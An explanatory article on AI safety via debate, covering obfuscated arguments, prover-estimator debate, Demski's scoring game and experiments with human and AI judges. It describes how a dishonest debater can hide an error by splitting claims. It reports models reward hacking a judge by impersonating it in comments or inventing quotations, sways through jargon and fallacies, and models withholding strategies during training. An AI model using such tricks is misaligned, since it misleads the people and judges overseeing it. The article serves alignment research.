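In *Debate update*, published in December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, with a fatal error that neither player can locate. Recursion payments don't solve this problem. Such arguments are finite and end in claims the judge can check.

They illustrated this with RSA-2048, a very large number that tests show to be composite but is extremely hard to factor. A dishonest player claims that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above it. The honest player knows that one of these claims is false, but if X is well chosen, each is equally likely to be the false one, and reliably picking it out would mean being able to factor the number. In the number-list example, by contrast, the opponent knew every subtotal and could go straight to the error.

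A debater can defend any false claim F by choosing a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, then asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and nobody knows which. Splitting each part in the same way gives four claims with one error among them, then eight, and 1,024 after ten rounds. An honest argument of the same size would have no errors, so a judge who checks one step of each argument will almost always find both steps correct.

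Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the RSA example to cause trouble, since the honest player could explain that factoring is hard. They were more worried that they could build convincing obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. An honest player with long experience in physics might sense that an argument was suspicious but be unable to justify this to the judge.

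Barnes's reply to Demski assumed that the honest player could find the flaw in a bad argument. If the honest player can't, a short argument tree no longer guarantees a win, because the dishonest answer can appear to have a short tree too. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive several flaws. For players limited to polynomial time, they put the limit at the complexity class MA, which is like NP except that the checker can make random choices and is occasionally wrong. They thought many important decisions couldn't be justified within these limits. Amplification has a similar weakness, since a person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer.

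### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed response so far. One player, Alice, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims. The other, Bob, only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, not find the flaw. Alice then chooses a subclaim to continue with and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.

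Alice starts with a small reward that tends to be larger the more Bob believes her answer. In each round she splits the chosen subclaim further, and Bob estimates the probability of each new part. If these estimates imply a different probability for the subclaim than he gave before, Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the change and loses if she got it wrong. In the last round, a human's judgement on a narrow question replaces Bob's estimates. The human only needs to answer that question honestly, so the incentive to break up an argument comes from the scoring rather than from how much the judge trusts the players.

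Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true one, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error falls to about one point. She can't win much from errors this small. But if Bob gives the parts of a sound argument low probabilities of being true, an honest Alice can keep choosing the subclaim he has most underestimated until he contradicts himself or the human corrects him. The stakes grow each round so that this final gain outweighs her earlier losses.

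Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her expected reward close to what her correct answers earn, using a limited amount of extra computation. The bound on his computation grows quickly with the number of subclaims per round, *q*, because it contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

An honest Alice is guaranteed a reward only if she can answer all her own subclaims and her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if the chance that its conclusion changes is at most ρ times ε whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

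Arguments in which every part must be true are much less stable. In the number list, an error in either half makes the total wrong, so ρ equals the number of parts, 2. The theory suggests that training needs on the order of ρ*ᵈ* debates to get a useful signal from an argument with *d* levels. For a million numbers and twenty levels, that is about a million debates, no better than checking parts at random. Long mathematical proofs have the same difficulty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested having the players write those in a form a computer can check.

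Without stability, Bob can defeat a correct argument by assigning low probabilities to many of its parts. The protocol then rejects a true answer but doesn't reward a false one. The original main theorem contained an error because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the revision of July 2026 uses the definition above.

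The corrected theorem partly meets Demski's demand for a truthful equilibrium. It shows that a suitable Bob exists and is fairly small, but not that ordinary training would produce him. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) argues that a developer would also need other evidence before relying on the protocol, using the example of an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The evidence would have to show that the models hadn't avoided successful strategies during training to keep those strategies from being reinforced, and that human judgements were reliable enough on the questions humans had to judge. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety case on this basis.

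## Debate that relies on counterarguments instead of factored cognition

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski looked for an argument for AI debate that would hold even if people can't split hard questions into checkable parts. He started from a hypothesis about human values.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had warned that searching for the option a person would rate highest may turn up something terrible that looks wonderful, even with a perfect model of the person's judgement. He later proposed that there are no "indescribable hellworlds", meaning that if an outcome violates a person's values, there is always some way to explain to that person why it is bad. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. He didn't think the hypothesis was clearly true or clearly false, but he found it hard to see how an outcome could violate our values if nobody could ever explain the violation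 to us.

Someone still has to find the defeaters. An AI trained only to argue against proposals might learn to talk people out of anything, and its developers would have no independent way to tell real defeaters from fake ones. Demski therefore extended the hypothesis from outcomes to arguments. His case has two assumptions and a conclusion:

1. If a proposal is bad enough, there is an explanation that would show the human why.
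2. If an argument is bad, there is also an explanation of why it is bad. This applies to arguments against proposals, to arguments against those arguments, and so on at every level.
3. A game that punishes players for using arguments with defeaters could therefore train them to argue honestly, and very bad proposals would not survive it.

One commenter thought the second assumption was stronger than Armstrong's hypothesis, because the human has to understand the description of a flaw and also see that the argument has it. For example, most people can understand the complaint that a medical study counted some patients twice, but far fewer could confirm it from the study's data.

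Another commenter imagined a debate in which the arguments keep getting longer. One player spends ten minutes explaining why we should do X, the other spends twenty explaining why that is wrong, and the first replies for forty. Each speech is convincing, and each reply explains why the previous speech only seemed convincing. Every argument has a defeater, but the human is no closer to knowing what to do.

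### A game that rewards conceding

In Demski's game, one player makes a proposal. The players then take turns, and after each turn the human judges only the new statement, assuming that nobody will defeat it. A player who seems to have defeated the previous statement gains 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. A player who concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0. The debate ends when neither player has more to say, or at random after any turn.

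In Demski's example, a human has found a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the human may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying donuts for colleagues instead. This convinces the human, so the second AI gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first AI replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat donuts. This also convinces the human, and the second AI concedes. Both AIs finish on −1.

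Honesty is an equilibrium of this game if debates are likely enough to continue. An honest opponent answers a fake defeater with a real one on the next turn and concedes to a real defeater, so a player who has no real defeater does best by conceding.

The size of the penalty matters because the debate might end before the opponent can reply. Suppose it ends after each turn with probability *p*, and an honest opponent refutes any lie if the debate continues. A player who has no honest reply can either concede, for 0 points, or lie. A lie earns 1 point immediately, but the player loses 2 points if the opponent refutes it, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. The expected value of lying is therefore 1 − 2(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.1, this is −0.8, so conceding is better.

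With a penalty of only 1, as in a zero-sum game, the expected value of the lie is 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p*, or +0.1 in the example. A debater would then gain on average by lying in any debate that might end early, because the liar might get the last word. To deter lying, the penalty has to be larger than 1/(1 − *p*), so a penalty of 2 is enough if *p* is below one half.

Scores also have to add up over the debate. If the judge scored only the debate as a whole, a player who was already losing would have no reason to stop lying. With a running score, the player risks losing another 2 points with each new lie.

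### The case for zero-sum payoffs

Vojtech Kovarik had also analysed debate as a protection against hidden flaws in arguments, but concluded that the payoffs must be zero-sum. In Kovarik's example, a player notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the player's chance of winning by 5%, with a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The player should speak up if a confused judge declares a draw, but keep quiet if both players lose when the judge is confused. Kovarik argued that almost any departure from zero-sum payoffs has this problem, because the players can then protect their combined payoff by ignoring each other's mistakes.

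Demski's game has no penalty for confusing the judge, but he agreed that the broader worry applied to it. Each convincing defeater takes one point from the players' combined score. If players can always find a fake defeater, the game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by hurting the other but both do better if neither does. A player who doubts the opponent's honesty may resign early to avoid repeatedly losing 2 points.

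Early resignation would also be hard to interpret. Honest players concede as soon as they have no true objection, so short debates could mean that training has succeeded or that the players have learned to avoid the risk of objecting. Either way, the players would get little practice at refuting lies.

Demski saw one advantage in his own game, where both players can be honest. If developers had a tool that could detect a model planning to deceive, they could punish deception in both players. In the zero-sum game, punishing deception could stop the second player from learning its role, which Demski took to be defending a worse answer than the first player's. He noted that developers would lose this advantage if they required the second player to offer an answer before conceding, because the first player might already have given the best one.

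### Shah's objections to the scoring

Shah doubted that the new payoffs solved a problem. He argued that an honest player in an ordinary zero-sum debate can always answer a dishonest statement, because Demski assumes that every such statement has a defeater. The honest player wins if the exchange reaches a true statement with no convincing reply before time runs out.

Demski considered a second player who faces an honest opponent and has run out of honest objections. This player will certainly lose by conceding, but might win by lying until the debate ends, if it can always find something convincing to say. Shah replied that the first player's best strategy would still be honesty, and that developers could use the first player's answers. Demski agreed that an honest equilibrium existed, but thought it was weak because the second player would do no worse by lying.

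Shah's next objection was that the penalty of 2 also deters honest players. Suppose the first player opens with a lie. The second can refute it and gain 1 point, but will lose 2 if the first player finds a convincing false reply. If the chance of such a reply is *q*, refuting the lie is worth 1 − 2*q* on average, which is negative when *q* is above one half. The second player then does better by conceding and letting the lie stand, which Demski called "really bad".

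Shah also showed that changing the scoring could not solve the problem in the worst case, where every argument, honest or not, has a convincing reply. Nothing in the game then distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones. Every honest strategy has a dishonest counterpart that does equally well, so no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium.

Shah's solution was to assume that at least some good arguments have no convincing reply. Demski was reluctant to assume even this, because he suspected that for any claim, a search through all possible texts would find one that persuaded a human to reject it.

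Demski could still argue that lies are harder to find than true objections, so training might produce honest players even if perfect players would have no reason to be honest. Once both players were mostly honest, a small change towards lying would produce clumsy lies that the opponent could easily refute. To benefit from lying, a player would have to invent "the whole art of lying" in a single training update. Demski offered this as the best version of what he had been assuming, but thought it would be hard to become confident in it. He said that spelling it out had made him somewhat less confident in debate, including ordinary debate.

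It also removed most of the reason for the new payoffs. Demski had introduced them to stop a dishonest player from arguing forever, but if lies are hard to find, such a player will usually run out of them under zero-sum scoring too. He concluded that the situation would have to be "pretty weird" for the payoffs to help, and added a note to the post conceding the point.

### What Plato had for lunch

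Shah gave up a claim of his own in the same exchange. He had argued that Demski's assumptions imply weak factored cognition, which would mean that Demski had not found a way to do without it. Shah's argument used a tree of questions, built by asking for the best objection to a correct answer, then the best reply to that objection, and so on until no objection remained. He thought the human could verify the answer from this tree if the human trusted the players to have found the best objection at each point.

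Demski's counterexample was the question of what Plato ate two days before meeting Socrates. Suppose the true answer is fish, but no evidence of this survives, so no tree of arguments supports it. A player who correctly answers "fish" loses to the objection that there is no argument for it.

Shah replied that by a correct answer he meant the one we would want from an AI given everything it knows, which in this case would be that nobody can tell. Demski then pointed to problems in PSPACE. HCH can presumably answer them, but Demski had no reason to think his game could, because an answer may lose if its defender can't give the human enough reason to believe it.

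Shah realised that he had been treating an answer as honest if the arguments for it eventually leave no defeaters. Such answers have trees, but we can't infer anything from this about the other questions that HCH could answer, and he and Demski agreed that the argument had little to do with factored cognition. Demski's case for debate therefore doesn't depend on factored cognition, but its conclusion is also weaker. Debate is meant to prevent people from being manipulated into accepting bad answers, and isn't guaranteed to find every good one.

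### Why only NP

The PSPACE result needs a judge who trusts unchallenged claims, but Demski wanted the human to judge each claim on its merits. An answer can then win only if the human could check the argument for it, which limits the game to NP.

Shah at first thought that a single statement should be enough for NP, as it is in the analysis by Irving and colleagues. Demski replied with an example of a judge who makes mistakes. An AI recommends routes to a human who can add up distances, but who approves any route the AI calls "peaceful" or "democratic" without checking it. If the debate ends after one statement, the AI can win with a bad route by describing it in one of these words. If an opponent can then point out the false distance, the human can be led to check it. The second turn only gets the human to where a perfect judge would have been after the first. Demski described debate's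 extra power as being "eaten up by error correction", and Shah accepted this explanation.

Demski proposes letting the human judge consult an earlier, frozen debate system, which could extend debate to problems beyond NP. Suppose a player claims that a route is the shortest possible. The judge can't check this alone, but could ask the earlier system for a shorter route and believe the claim if it finds none. Each round of training would need its own safety argument, because an error in the earlier system could mislead the judge of the later one.

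### Experiments with human judges

If lies are harder to find and defend than true objections, debate should move real judges towards the truth. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested whether it does, though none used Demski's scoring.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after AI systems argued about them. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%. Consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time, lowered it by 1.3%. People who already held mainstream beliefs gained the most from debate.

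In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with a total of 507 people. The debates were about little-known developments in science and technology, and about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Consultancy made no significant difference. Combining the votes of small groups, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%.

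*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) studied a weakness much like the one in Demski's example of the "peaceful" route. Each of 369 people read one AI-written debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring, which gives undue weight to what the reader learns first. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. Only 30% of participants could identify that side afterwards.

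This effect is probably larger than such tricks would usually have, since Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so no opponent pointed out the trick. The experiment therefore didn't test Demski's assumption that people can correct such errors when someone explains them. Participants who identified the manipulating side chose it less often than the others did (48% of the time versus 63%), but they may just have been more careful readers.

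### Experiments with AI judges

AI judges benefited less consistently. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts after a debate. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time, but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. The researchers suggested that this could challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The result is weak evidence against debate itself, because the researchers had instructed some judges to hold the false belief, and those judges may just have followed their instructions more firmly. In panels of different models, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer less often (11.1%) than a wrong one (27.8%).

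Demski's game lets a player concede instead of inventing an objection. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave a critic similar freedom. One AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, another agreed or disagreed with it, and both could win. They compared this with a single AI defending its own solution before the same, weaker judge. Debate improved the judge's score, which gave equal weight to right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

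Debate had no effect in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. The commenter who said that a human must see that an explanation applies had described much the same failure. Replies after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference in any pair, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that later rounds eliminate bad objections.

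Demski's remaining argument is about training, which these experiments did not include. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, including Shah, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker model as judge. The Gemini model played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. Alice's reward was her share of the judge's votes, and Bob's was the rest.

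Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments that impersonated it. Her accuracy fell after an early peak of 72.6%. With Bob, her accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers gave an accuracy of 77.3%.

Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when he was instructed to confirm correct solutions. Demski expected this behaviour from zero-sum scoring. Alice's solutions still improved, which fits Shah's view that the first player can be useful whatever the second does. In preliminary runs, allowing draws gave results no better than training without a critic.

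Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the length of Bob's criticisms, because otherwise he won almost every debate by writing at length. They think debate training teaches players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. When the researchers weakened the judge further, Bob invented quotations and the judge believed them. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more reliable and her solutions more accurate. This supports Demski's idea that a further round can correct a bad objection, although Alice's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

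In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a substitute for training that needs less compute. It sampled many solutions to each of 28 questions and favoured those that the judge scored highest. On programming problems and formal proofs, adding a critic made this method less likely to select solutions that merely fooled the judge. Adding a reply to the critic helped with programming and visual puzzles but made results worse on proofs.

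Selecting the most effective criticisms brought no clear gain over using ordinary ones. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not train alongside Alice was no better than no critic. The difference may come from the method, because sampling can't show what a model would learn over many questions, including tricks that work on the judge every time.
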